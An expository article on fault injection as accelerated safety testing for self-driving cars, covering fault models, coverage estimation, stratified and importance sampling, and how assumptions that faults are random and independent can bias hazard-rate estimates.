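# Fault injection as accelerated safety testing for autonomous systems, and the assumption that faults are random and independent

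## What fault injection tests, and why ordinary driving is too slow

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose. Engineers corrupt a sensor reading, a calculation or a message while the system runs, and check whether it stays safe. The practice goes back to the 1970s, when hardware engineers shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effect on the rest of the machine. It later spread to software, aerospace, robotics and self-driving cars.

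In one simple test of a self-driving car, a simulated car approaches an obstacle that its software has already detected. The tester's program deletes the obstacle from the car's list of detected objects for one camera frame, and the tester watches whether the car still brakes. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) ran this test and many others on two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Nvidia's DriveAV. The simulated cars received new sensor data 7.5 times a second, so the obstacle vanished for about 0.13 seconds. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed out of its lane. For comparison, Jha and colleagues also ran each scenario 50 times without injected faults.

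None of the single-frame deletions, made at random moments, led to a hazard. Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to tracking. The software keeps a running record of each object, so an object missing from one frame stays in the record. DriveAV also had a separate neural network that detected only drivable space and kept working when the object list was wrong. These results are reassuring about brief dropouts at random moments, but whether they apply to real driving depends on how long real dropouts last and when they occur.

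### Where a fault can go in

Engineers call a self-driving car's software the driving stack because it works in stages. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR (a laser range-finder). Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a related step, localisation, places the car on a map. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into throttle, brake and steering commands. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the camera captures her image, perception detects her 30 metres ahead, prediction estimates that she will be in the lane in two seconds, planning lowers the target speed and control applies the brakes. The cycle then repeats from the car's new position. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*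 (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a current version with an additional checker that runs alongside the other stages and can reject the plan or switch the car to a fallback.

A tester can inject faults at any of these stages. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that delays the time stamps on sensor data (a long enough delay amounts to a lost frame) and shifts a sensor's recorded mounting position to mimic misalignment. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects camera and LiDAR faults into Apollo. The rig in *FaultGene* also injects faults into the computing hardware, flipping single bits in processor registers and letting the wrong values carry through later calculations. *AVFI* (2019), an early injector for self-driving cars, can also target chosen neurons and layers inside a neural network.

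The third option is to overwrite what one stage passes to the next, which is how the obstacle disappeared in the opening test. Jha and colleagues corrupted obstacle classes, obstacle distances, lane types and the final driving commands. They set bounded values, such as brake pressure, to their maximum or minimum, but only doubled or halved unbounded ones, because the driving software might have detected more extreme values. *Perception Simplex* (2022) injects missed obstacles into the detector's output and sorts the runs by whether the car collides, stops safely but cannot go on, or passes the obstacle safely. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues distort what perception passes to the planning and control modules. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction, 9,661 of them with distortions such as phantom vehicles, missed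 vehicles, blind regions and perception delays of roughly 0.3 or 0.6 seconds.

Overwriting an output is easy and works on any car, whatever sensors it carries, but the tester no longer knows what physical event would have produced the corruption, or how often. A pedestrian deleted from the output, for example, could have almost any cause, whereas hardware engineers can study what makes a bit flip.

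A test at any stage needs a fault model, which lists the faults the test can inject, with their locations, values, timing and duration. A transient fault appears and then disappears, an intermittent one keeps returning, like a loose LiDAR cable that cuts out when it gets hot, and a permanent one stays until it is repaired. Nascimento and colleagues simulate an intermittent fault by drawing a random number at every simulation cycle, and a permanent one by drawing once at the start and keeping the result for the whole run.

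### Faults, errors, failures and where they come from

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or disturbance, such as a bit that flips because of electrical interference. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as a stored distance of 60 metres to a pedestrian who is 30 metres away. A failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the component or system, such as the perception system reporting the pedestrian at 60 metres. That report is in turn a fault in the planner's input, and it can lead to a wrong plan and late braking, which is a failure of the car as a whole. A hazard is vehicle behaviour or a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian too fast.

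Most faults do not make the car unsafe. Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 bit-flip faults into the graphics processor running DriveAV. Only 1.9% altered the throttle, brake or steering commands, and none of those made the car unsafe. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the driving software, which the researchers expected backup systems to handle.

Deleting an obstacle technically injects an error, because the tester writes the wrong state directly and skips whatever would have caused it. Jha and colleagues call both kinds of corruption "faults" for simplicity. Skipping the cause doesn't matter when testing how the car reacts, but it does when estimating how often the car will have to react, because at least three sources of danger can make an obstacle vanish from the list.

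A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time in a component's life, but a rate can describe how often such failures occur. ISO 26262, the basic functional-safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, includes numerical targets for these rates. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, code or manufacture and recurs whenever its conditions recur. For example, a bug might make the software drop an object whenever two cyclists overlap in the image. Because software failures like this are not random, ISO 26262 relies on rules for how engineers specify, write and test the code, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains.

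A system can also fail when nothing is broken. A detector may work exactly as designed and still miss an overturned lorry because it learned from pictures of upright ones. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the intended design. A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with such limits. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the standard's own examples is an emergency brake that fires when there is no reason to brake. Nascimento and colleagues describe a case in which an insect landed on a car's rear camera, and the software that stitches together the all-round view drew a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

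The same symptom can have any of these origins. Jha and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot sped up after the car ahead changed lanes, then recognised the next vehicle too late. They attribute the crash to a design problem in perception, but note that a fault during operation could have delayed recognition with the same result. Injecting a delay would reproduce the crash in either case. However, a stray bit flip would coincide with the lane change only by chance, whereas a weakness in recognising suddenly revealed vehicles would cause a delay at exactly that moment.

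### How far a car would have to drive

Waiting for real faults to occur in ordinary driving, instead of injecting them, would require driving too far. In Germany in 2019, 3,046 people died in road traffic, about four for every billion kilometres driven. From this rate, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that the average human driver travels at least 250 million kilometres before causing a fatality.

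Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car does at least as well. The car drives N kilometres and nobody dies. If the true chance of a fatal accident were p per kilometre, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The tester wants a car that is no better than the acceptable rate to have only a small chance, α, of getting through by luck. Setting (1 − p)^N to be at most α and solving for N gives

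N ≥ −ln(α) / p

since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny. For 95% confidence α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. With p at one in 250 million, the car has to cover about 750 million kilometres without a single death.

The factor of three is needed because a car that kills someone every 250 million kilometres on average still has a 37% chance of covering its first 250 million without a death. That chance falls to 14% over 500 million kilometres and 5% over 750 million. Betschinske and colleagues report the same rule from an annex to ISO 21448. The rule is derived from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that happen independently and at a constant average rate.

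Driving 750 million kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour takes 15 million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 17 years, and success would show only that the car is no worse than the average human. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a fatality rate a thousand times lower than the human one, and calculate that demonstrating it would take a billion hours of driving, or some thirty billion miles. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) cites an argument that gives a similar figure. If a million cars each drive one hour a day and the fleet has one catastrophic failure every thousand days, it averages a billion hours between failures, and demonstrating that rate would take several billion hours of testing.

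This calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same Poisson reasoning, a tester who decides beforehand to allow one death needs about 1.2 billion kilometres of driving. The tester can't decide this after a death because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a failed test would give an unsafe system more than the stated 5% chance of passing. The tester has to start a new test instead, after changing the system if the event was serious enough.

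There are ways to reduce the driving required. An assessor may have good reasons to think the car safe before testing begins, and conservative Bayesian inference takes these into account without giving them too much weight. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it reduces the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that counting injuries instead of deaths cuts the data needed by a factor of about a hundred. However, a low injury rate does not establish a low death rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar objection to counting the moments when a safety driver has to take over, because the link between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the rare, difficult cases. They also note that a company could easily accumulate miles on empty roads.

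According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles can support a reliability claim only if the car drove them all on the same version of the software. On the strictest reading, any change restarts the count from zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after changing a single line of planning code, nobody can know whether the change has introduced a failure that was absent from the first thirty billion miles. In practice, developers change far more than a line. Waymo updated its software during the 51 months of public-road testing that Zhao, Robu and colleagues analysed in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Salako and Muhammad, however, point to newer statistical work that carries some of the earlier evidence over to the changed software, provided the assessor can justify certain assumptions, such as that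 the change was an improvement.

### What the shortcut assumes

Fault injection removes the wait for a fault to occur. Jha and colleagues needed five minutes per simulated run, so 800 bit flips in one driving scenario took them 2.7 days, and they could repeat the whole batch after a software update. Such a batch measures how the car behaves once a fault has occurred. To turn that into a claim about risk on the road, the tester has to make many assumptions about the faults themselves, four of which matter most.

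The first is that the distribution of injected faults is representative, meaning that their kinds and frequencies match those the car will encounter in service, or that the tester knows enough to reweight them to match. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm every month checks the battery and the siren. If dust in the sensing chamber is the more likely problem, the alarm can pass every test and still fail to sound in a fire.

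Faults are independent of the situation if they are no more likely in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. A tester relies on this assumption when injecting faults at random moments and treating the share of bad outcomes as the share to expect on the road. The assumption can be wrong. For example, an umbrella that breaks one day in three hundred would be a minor nuisance if the day were random, because most days are dry, but umbrellas tend to break in storms, when people need them.

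Faults can also be assumed to be independent over time, meaning that an error at one moment does not make an error at the next more likely. Deleting an obstacle for one frame and then restoring it is a reasonable imitation of a detector whose misses occur one at a time. Errors in a phone call from a tunnel are not independent in this way. If one word drops out, the next probably will too, and the listener loses the sentence.

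Cars carry several kinds of sensor partly so that one can cover for another. Independence between channels is the assumption that these redundant subsystems fail together no more often than they would by chance, which would make a joint failure very rare. Two alarm clocks provide the same kind of backup, but a single power cut stops both if they are plugged into the same wall socket.

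## How injected faults yield a failure rate

Suppose a car's front camera freezes about once every 1,000 hours of driving. Over a million hours it freezes about 1,000 times, say 300 times on motorways and 700 times in towns. If the car leaves its lane after 1% of the motorway freezes and 2% of the town freezes, there will be 3 hazards on motorways and 14 in towns, or 17 per million hours.

The same calculation for every fault in the fault model is

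hazard rate = Σ_f λ(f) × Σ_s P(s | f) × P(hazard | f, s)

f is a fault, s is a driving situation, and Σ is the sum over all faults and situations. λ(f) is how many times fault f occurs per hour. P(s | f) is the chance that the car is in situation s when fault f occurs, and P(hazard | f, s) is the chance that a hazard follows. For the camera, the formula gives 0.001 × (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.000017 hazards per hour. The sum treats each fault as if it occurred alone. If a frozen camera and a LiDAR dropout can overlap, the tester has to enter the pair as a separate fault with its own rate.

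Injection measures only P(hazard | f, s). It can't measure the fault rate λ(f), because the tester decides when the fault occurs, so the rate has to come from field data such as repair records and logs. *Measurement-Based Analysis of System Dependability* likewise describes using injection to learn what happens between a fault and the system's recovery, and data from systems in service to learn which errors occur naturally.

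To find P(s | f), the probability that the car is in situation s when fault f occurs, the tester needs a record of what the car was doing each time the fault occurred. Without that record, testers usually assume that the fault is independent of the situation and replace P(s | f) with P(s), the share of driving time the car spends in situation s.

For computers in general, Arlat, in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, multiplies three probabilities: that a fault occurs, that the fault causes an error, and that the error causes a failure. Engineers have used the term coverage since the late 1960s for the probability that the system handles a fault safely, given that the fault has occurred. The frozen camera has a coverage of 98.3%, since 1.7% of freezes lead to a hazard. If c(f) is the coverage of fault f, the formula shortens to

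hazard rate = Σ_f λ(f) × (1 − c(f))

A small loss of coverage can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Arlat models two identical computers, one of which takes over when the other breaks. Repairs take hours and breakdowns are months apart, so both computers are rarely broken at once. But two computers break down twice as often as one, and in the model every failed takeover brings the system down. If 99% of takeovers succeed, the pair fails about a fiftieth as often as a single computer. At 90% it fails a fifth as often, and at 50% it fails as often as a single computer.

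### What the shortcut saves

A simple example is a car with two possible faults. Fault A, a brief LiDAR dropout, is common and nearly always harmless. Fault B, a stuck brake-pressure sensor, is rare and much more dangerous. The manufacturer wants to show that together they cause no more than 2 hazards in 10 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and allows each fault half that rate.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
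|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | once in 1,000 hours | once in 1,000,000 hours |
| How often it may cause a hazard | once in 10,000 occurrences | once in 10 occurrences |
| Hazards per hour at that limit | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Injections needed, all without a hazard | about 30,000 | 29 |
| Driving needed to meet the fault that often | 30 million hours | 29 million hours |

The rule for fatality-free driving also gives the number of injections needed for each fault, with injections counted instead of kilometres. Dividing 3 by the allowed chance of a hazard gives 30,000 injections for fault A and 30 for fault B, though the exact figure for fault B is 29.

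Establishing the same total by waiting for faults to occur in ordinary driving would take about 15 million hours without a hazard (3 divided by 2 × 10⁻⁷). A single car would have to drive day and night for 1,700 years. The 30,000 injections, at the five minutes per run that Jha and colleagues needed, take 104 days on one machine or about a day on a hundred.

Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and so does the total. The total can exceed 2 × 10⁻⁷ only if at least one fault exceeds its own limit, and such a fault had at most a 5% chance of producing no hazard in its test.

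Fault B needs so few injections only because it is rare. If the sensor sticks once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the manufacturer believes, the same 29 clean runs limit its contribution to 10⁻⁶ an hour. The total then rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the target, and the injection results would not reveal the mistake. A fault missing from the list is worse, because it contributes zero to the formula's total. One that occurs once in a million hours and causes a hazard half the time would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which alone exceeds the target.

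The runs also have to vary in the way real occurrences of the fault do. Replaying the same dropout on the same stretch of road 30,000 times adds no information after the first run.

### Two ways to get the rate wrong

A tester who doesn't know the rates might inject faults A and B equally often. Suppose both are exactly at their limits. Of 1,000 injections, 500 are dropouts, which cause 0.05 hazards on average, and 500 are stuck sensors, which cause 50. About 5% of injections end in a hazard. The two faults together occur 0.001001 times an hour, and multiplying this by 5% gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ hazards an hour, or one in 20,000 hours. The true rate is one in 5 million hours, so the tester has overstated the risk about 250-fold.

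The test overstates the failure rate because stuck sensors make up half of the injected faults but only about one in a thousand of the real ones. This can send engineers to the wrong problem, even if overstating the rate seems safe. The brake sensor accounts for 99.9% of the hazards in the test but only half of those on the road.

Injecting every kind of fault equally often can also understate the risk. If the common dropout were the dangerous fault and the rare stuck sensor nearly harmless, the same calculation would give half the true rate. The understatement can grow with the number of kinds. With a hundred kinds, the estimate can be up to a hundred times too low if one kind accounts for nearly all real faults and is the only dangerous one. Testers can avoid this error by estimating the hazard probability of each kind separately, multiplying it by the rate at which that kind occurs, and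 adding the results.

A tester can get every fault rate right and still badly misjudge the hazard rate by assuming that faults occur independently of the situation. Suppose a detector loses an object once in 1,000 hours. The loss causes a hazard half the time if it happens beside a pedestrian at night, and is otherwise harmless. The car spends 1% of its driving time beside pedestrians at night. A tester who assumes independence calculates 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is one hazard in 200,000 hours.

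But the detector uses camera images, and people in dark clothes are hard to see at night. Suppose that 80% of the losses occur near pedestrians at night. The hazard rate is then 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 per hour, or one hazard every 2,500 hours, which is 80 times the tester's estimate.

The tester measured the 0.5 correctly, so more injections would not help. The overall fault rate is also correct. In a million hours of driving, the detector loses 1,000 objects, as expected, but 800 of those losses fall within the 10,000 hours that the car spends beside pedestrians at night. The rate in those hours is 0.08 an hour, compared with 0.0002 in the remaining hours. A maintenance log that only counts faults would not show this difference, so the tester needs one that also records where and when each fault happened.

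*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes the condition that triggers a malfunction from the situation in which the malfunction can hurt someone. In its examples, glare makes the detector miss the vehicle in front, and a short gap to that vehicle on a motorway makes the miss dangerous. Sun glare and short gaps may well be nearly independent, in which case P(s) is a fair substitute for P(s | f). Darkness, however, contributes to both the malfunction and the danger, because it hides a pedestrian from the camera and leaves the car less time to react once it detects her.

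The situation can matter even for faults in computing hardware, which have no connection with what the car sees. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected faults into the Thor microprocessor while it processed different input sequences. The share of errors that went undetected varied by more than five percentage points between sequences. If a processor detects 95% of errors, a five-point drop in detection doubles the number it misses.

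Folkesson and Karlsson also propose a way to predict the coverage for one input sequence from injections made with another. This can be done by estimating the coverage of each part of the program separately and weighting it by how often the new input makes that part run. Testers can use the same idea to deliberately choose dangerous situations and then correct for this with a likelihood ratio, provided they know how common those situations are.

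### From failure acceleration to weighted coverage

Chillarege and Bowen (1989), in *Understanding large system failures*, introduced the term "failure acceleration" for speeding up failures by injecting faults. They worked at IBM, where field failure records were too incomplete to show how large systems break down, so they injected faults into a commercial transaction-processing system. Only 16% of the faults led to a total loss of the system's main service. They also judged that operators might have repaired at least 41% of the errors before the system failed completely.

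Some of the errors did no harm at first but caused a catastrophic failure when the system later changed its operating state. Chillarege and Bowen called these errors "potential hazards". For example, a five-minute simulation of forward driving would miss an error that corrupted a setting the car uses only when reversing. The tester would count the run as safe and underestimate the hazard rate.

To shorten the wait further, a tester can inject errors directly, for example by deleting an obstacle from the car's object list. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) point out that this requires a mapping from real software faults to the errors they cause. They used field data from one release of a large IBM operating system to generate errors that would resemble those caused by software faults rather than by broken hardware.

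A French group meanwhile worked on estimating coverage from injections. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes to check whether the protective mechanisms worked. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, then connected such tests to the rate at which faults occur. They describe each experiment by the fault injected and what the computer is doing at the time, which they call its activity. They recommend drawing both at random from the faults and activities expected in service to get the least biased estimate. In a car, the activity corresponds to the driving situation.

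Their example was Delta-4, a European design for a network of computers that keeps working when one of them breaks. The test network had four nodes, each with a host computer and a network controller, and a faulty controller was supposed to detect its own error and disconnect its node. Arlat and colleagues forced pins on the chips of one controller to zero or one while the nodes exchanged messages. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or about ten weeks of testing. In a typical batch, 93% of the injected faults caused an error, and the other 7% could not be used to measure how well the network copes with errors.

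An early version of the network tolerated only 85% of the faults that took effect. After the controller gained better self-checking and the team used the injections to debug the communication software, the network still failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 such faults. That is a coverage of 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

Within these limits, the share of faults that got through could be anywhere from 0.30% to 0.66%, a more than twofold range. Arlat and colleagues put the coverage into a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. If the network can survive losing two nodes at once, its time to first failure in the model is about 2,000 times that of a single node, with limits of 800 and 4,000. If losing two nodes at once brings the network down, the figure is 500 times, with limits of 400 and 800.

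These figures are all ratios, so calculating the network's life in hours also requires the rate at which nodes fail, which forcing pins cannot measure. In the model, host computers account for 90% of node failures, and the network is assumed to handle all of these because the hosts vote on their results. The injections therefore tested the part responsible for the other 10%.

The length of each experiment can bias the result in either direction. When Arlat and colleagues measured how many errors the hardware detected, an error counted as covered only if the alarm came before the experiment ended, so stopping early made coverage look lower than it was. In a driving simulation that counts hazards, stopping early makes the system look safer than it is, because a run that would have ended in a collision a minute later is recorded as safe.

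ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, a general functional-safety standard for electronics, both recommend fault injection to show that malfunctions will not break safety requirements, according to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023). The paper also notes that trying every possible fault is impractical, so the tester has to choose a sample.

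If the tester draws faults at their natural frequencies, rare ones hardly appear. Among 1,000 faults drawn from the car with the LiDAR dropout and the stuck brake sensor, the stuck sensor would turn up about once. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the faults into classes, called strata, and choosing how many to inject from each. The tester estimates the coverage c_i of each class i and combines the estimates as

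coverage = Σ_i w_i × c_i

where the weight w_i is that class's share of all the faults that occur in service. In the example, the dropout has a weight of about 0.999 and the stuck sensor about 0.001. The uncovered share is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.0002. Multiplying by the total fault rate of 0.001001 gives the correct 2 × 10⁻⁷ hazards an hour, however many injections the tester spent on each fault.

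The uncertainty in the combined figure is harder to calculate. A common method assumes that the error in an estimate follows a bell curve, whose width depends on the observed share of failures. After 29 injections without a hazard, the observed share and the width are both zero, so the method implies that the system is certain never to fail. The exact calculation allows a hazard probability of up to 10%. In *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) examined how far the bell curve can be trusted when coverage is high, and derived confidence limits for stratified tests that don't rely on it. Of the three methods they tried, only one was practical to compute, and it often gave more cautious limits than the other two.

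Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, added Bayesian estimates, which combine the test results with a starting assumption about the coverage. They compared the methods on three hypothetical systems. Better statistics reduce the error from having few injections, but the weights still have to come from a source other than the injections. If the stuck sensor is ten times as common as the tester believes, all these methods will produce limits around the wrong value.

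Demonstrating very high coverage also takes many injections. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* gives the rule of thumb that demonstrating 99.999% coverage requires more than 100,000 data points. Testers can run fewer injections if they can show that groups of faults are equivalent, because one injection then represents its entire group.

### Why an oven works for chips and not for software

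Makers of physical parts had a way to shorten tests long before anyone drove a simulated car. In accelerated life testing, engineers run parts under harsher conditions than they will meet in service, so that they wear out sooner. A chip in a hot oven ages faster because heat speeds up the chemical reactions that damage it. The Arrhenius formula gives the size of the effect:

acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

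The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the reaction depends on heat. For example, engineers might test a chip at 125 °C that will run at 55 °C. If the reaction has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, the formula gives a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven correspond to nearly nine years of use.

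The engineers have to know which reaction will destroy the chip. If its activation energy is really 0.5 electronvolts, the acceleration factor is only 22, and the same test represents about two and a half years. The oven also must not cause damage that would never occur at 55 °C, such as a melted casing.

Injecting a fault every five minutes makes a LiDAR dropout that normally occurs once in 1,000 hours 12,000 times more frequent, and a sensor fault that normally occurs once in a million hours 12 million times more frequent. Because these factors differ, simply counting failures is misleading, just as counting broken chips would be if an oven aged one part of a chip a thousand times faster than another. No law of chemistry gives the factor for injected faults, so the tester has to calculate it from the rate at which each fault occurs in service.

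Heat does not reveal programming mistakes, because they are present from the start and don't develop through wear as hardware faults do. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that a program seems to fail at random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, and a failure occurs when one of them triggers a mistake.

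Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for 10 billion hours on average, more than a million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Software can be tested faster than real time if engineers can feed it inputs faster than the world does. If the program receives K inputs an hour in service and each takes R hours to test, the expected wait for a failure is

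test time = R × K × t / P

where t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the acceptable probability of failure. For a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the wait is only 16 days. At ten inputs a second, the rate for flight control, it is back to more than a million years. Slow systems also tend to need more computing time per input, and someone has to check every answer. Butler and Finelli conclude that the method works only for systems that nobody would normally call real-time. Self-driving cars, which take in new sensor data several times a second, are on the wrong side of that line.

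Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't shorten the wait enough either. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also argue that testing cannot confirm how well separately written versions of a program compensate for each other's mistakes. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system 1,000 times safer than it is.

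The argument concerns extreme reliability targets. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish more modest reliability, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only relatively modest levels can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he does not expect the approach to be practical for all software. He also warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

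Fault injection avoids the long wait only for faults that the tester can list and whose rates someone has measured, which excludes undiscovered bugs. Even a known bug is hard to fit into the formula, because its rate depends entirely on how often the situations that trigger it arise. For example, the bug that drops an object when two cyclists overlap occurs exactly as often as cyclists overlap, so P(s | f) is 1 for that situation, however little time the car spends in it. Injecting the same loss at random moments would mostly test the car on empty roads.

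## Oversampling dangerous conditions and correcting for it

A tester can choose dangerous moments to inject faults, rather than random ones, and correct the result afterwards. If a condition occurs 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Stratified sampling does something similar for a few classes of fault, but importance sampling also works for quantities that vary continuously, such as the gap another driver leaves when cutting in.

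Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of camera frames, independently from frame to frame, and the car hits her only if the detector misses her in six particular frames in a row. The chance of that is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester who simulates normal conditions needs about 100 collisions to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%, which means about 100 million runs.

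With importance sampling, 6,400 runs are enough. In normal operation, the disturbances follow a distribution p, which here gives a 10% chance of a miss in each frame. The tester draws the runs from a harsher distribution q, with, say, a 50% chance. The system then misses all six frames in one run in 64, so about 100 runs end in a collision. Each collision gets the weight p/q, the probability of those six misses in normal operation divided by their probability in the test. The ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for one frame and 0.000064 for six. The weights of 100 collisions add up to 0.0064, and dividing by 6,400 runs gives an estimated collision probability of one in a million.

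In general, x stands for everything the tester varies in a run, and F(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. After n runs,

estimate = (1/n) × Σ_i F(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

variance = (1/n) × (E_q[F(x) × (p(x)/q(x))²] − r²)

where r is the true probability of failure and E_q is the average over runs drawn from q. For the pedestrian, the square root of the variance comes to 10% of r, the same precision that plain simulation reaches with about 16,000 times as many runs.

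The variance would be zero if q produced only failures, in the same proportions as on the road. Every run would then carry the weight r, so a single run would give r exactly. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that using this ideal q requires already knowing r. They approximate it with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of runs, shifts q towards the ones that failed, and repeats.

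### What the correction needs

The tester can choose any q that gives some probability to every way the car can fail. Suppose the car also hits the pedestrian if the detector places her in the wrong lane, which happens on one approach in a million and raises the true risk from one in a million to two. If q leaves out misplacements, the estimate stays at one in a million, and its calculated error keeps shrinking as the tester adds runs.

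Including misplacements in q hardly helps if q produces them too rarely. If q produces one misplacement per ten million runs, each carries a weight of 10. A batch of 6,400 runs will almost certainly contain none, and a batch that contained one would put the risk at about one in 640. The estimate is right on average over all possible batches, but in almost every batch it is too low by half.

Feng, Sun and colleagues encountered this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), when they trained a neural network to choose q. When the network learned only from tests it had selected itself, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. If the network left out a manoeuvre that would probably have caused a crash, the training data never contained that crash, so nothing corrected the omission. Feng and colleagues instead collected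 the training data with a fixed rule, under which the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability of 1% and otherwise drives normally.

The weights also become harder to calculate when a run has many time steps. For the pedestrian, the tester can multiply six identical ratios because a miss in one frame has no effect on the next. If disturbances affect each other, each ratio has to use the probability of a disturbance given everything that came before it, and p has to include those probabilities. Feng and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the current state contains all the relevant history (a Markov assumption). In their model, what a driver does next depends only on the present positions and speeds of the vehicles. A driver who has been looking at a phone for five seconds violates the assumption, because positions and speeds don't record the distraction.

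Long runs can make the estimate unreliable even when the disturbances are independent. Suppose the tester doubles the chance of a miss from 10% to 20% throughout a drive of 300 frames, or 40 seconds at 7.5 frames a second. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 80 million, so a few runs among many millions would dominate the estimate. Changing only the six frames that matter keeps the average squared weight at 1.4. Feng and colleagues limit their weights in the same way. Nearly all the surrounding vehicles drive normally, and the network only sets the probability that the most threatening one does something hostile at a critical moment.

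### How much testing it saves

The main experiments vary the behaviour of other drivers rather than faults inside the car. The same formula applies to both, but other drivers are easier to study because researchers have recorded so many of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. In each run, a slower vehicle cut in ahead of the car. They took the speeds, gaps and times to collision from about 174,000 real lane changes, recorded by instrumented cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They stopped each test once the estimate was accurate to within 20% at 80% confidence.

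For conflicts, in which the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle, the test needed 364 runs instead of 5,900, a reduction by a factor of 16. Zhao and colleagues report a factor of 2,770 because they compare miles rather than runs. Ordinary driving contains one such lane change every 7.64 miles, whereas the simulation includes only the few seconds of the manoeuvre, and leaving out the uneventful miles accounts for a factor of about 170. Also in miles, they report factors of 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for moderate to fatal injuries. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of about 70 in the crash figure, if a simulated lane change covers the same distance in the crash test as in the conflict test.

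In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues attempted a much harder test, simulating six vehicles on a stretch of California motorway and varying about 500 quantities, including starting positions, speeds and part of the neural network that imitated human drivers. One of the two driving systems they tested steered from rendered camera images, so the test covered perception as well as planning. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. They also claim a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world driving, but much of that comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

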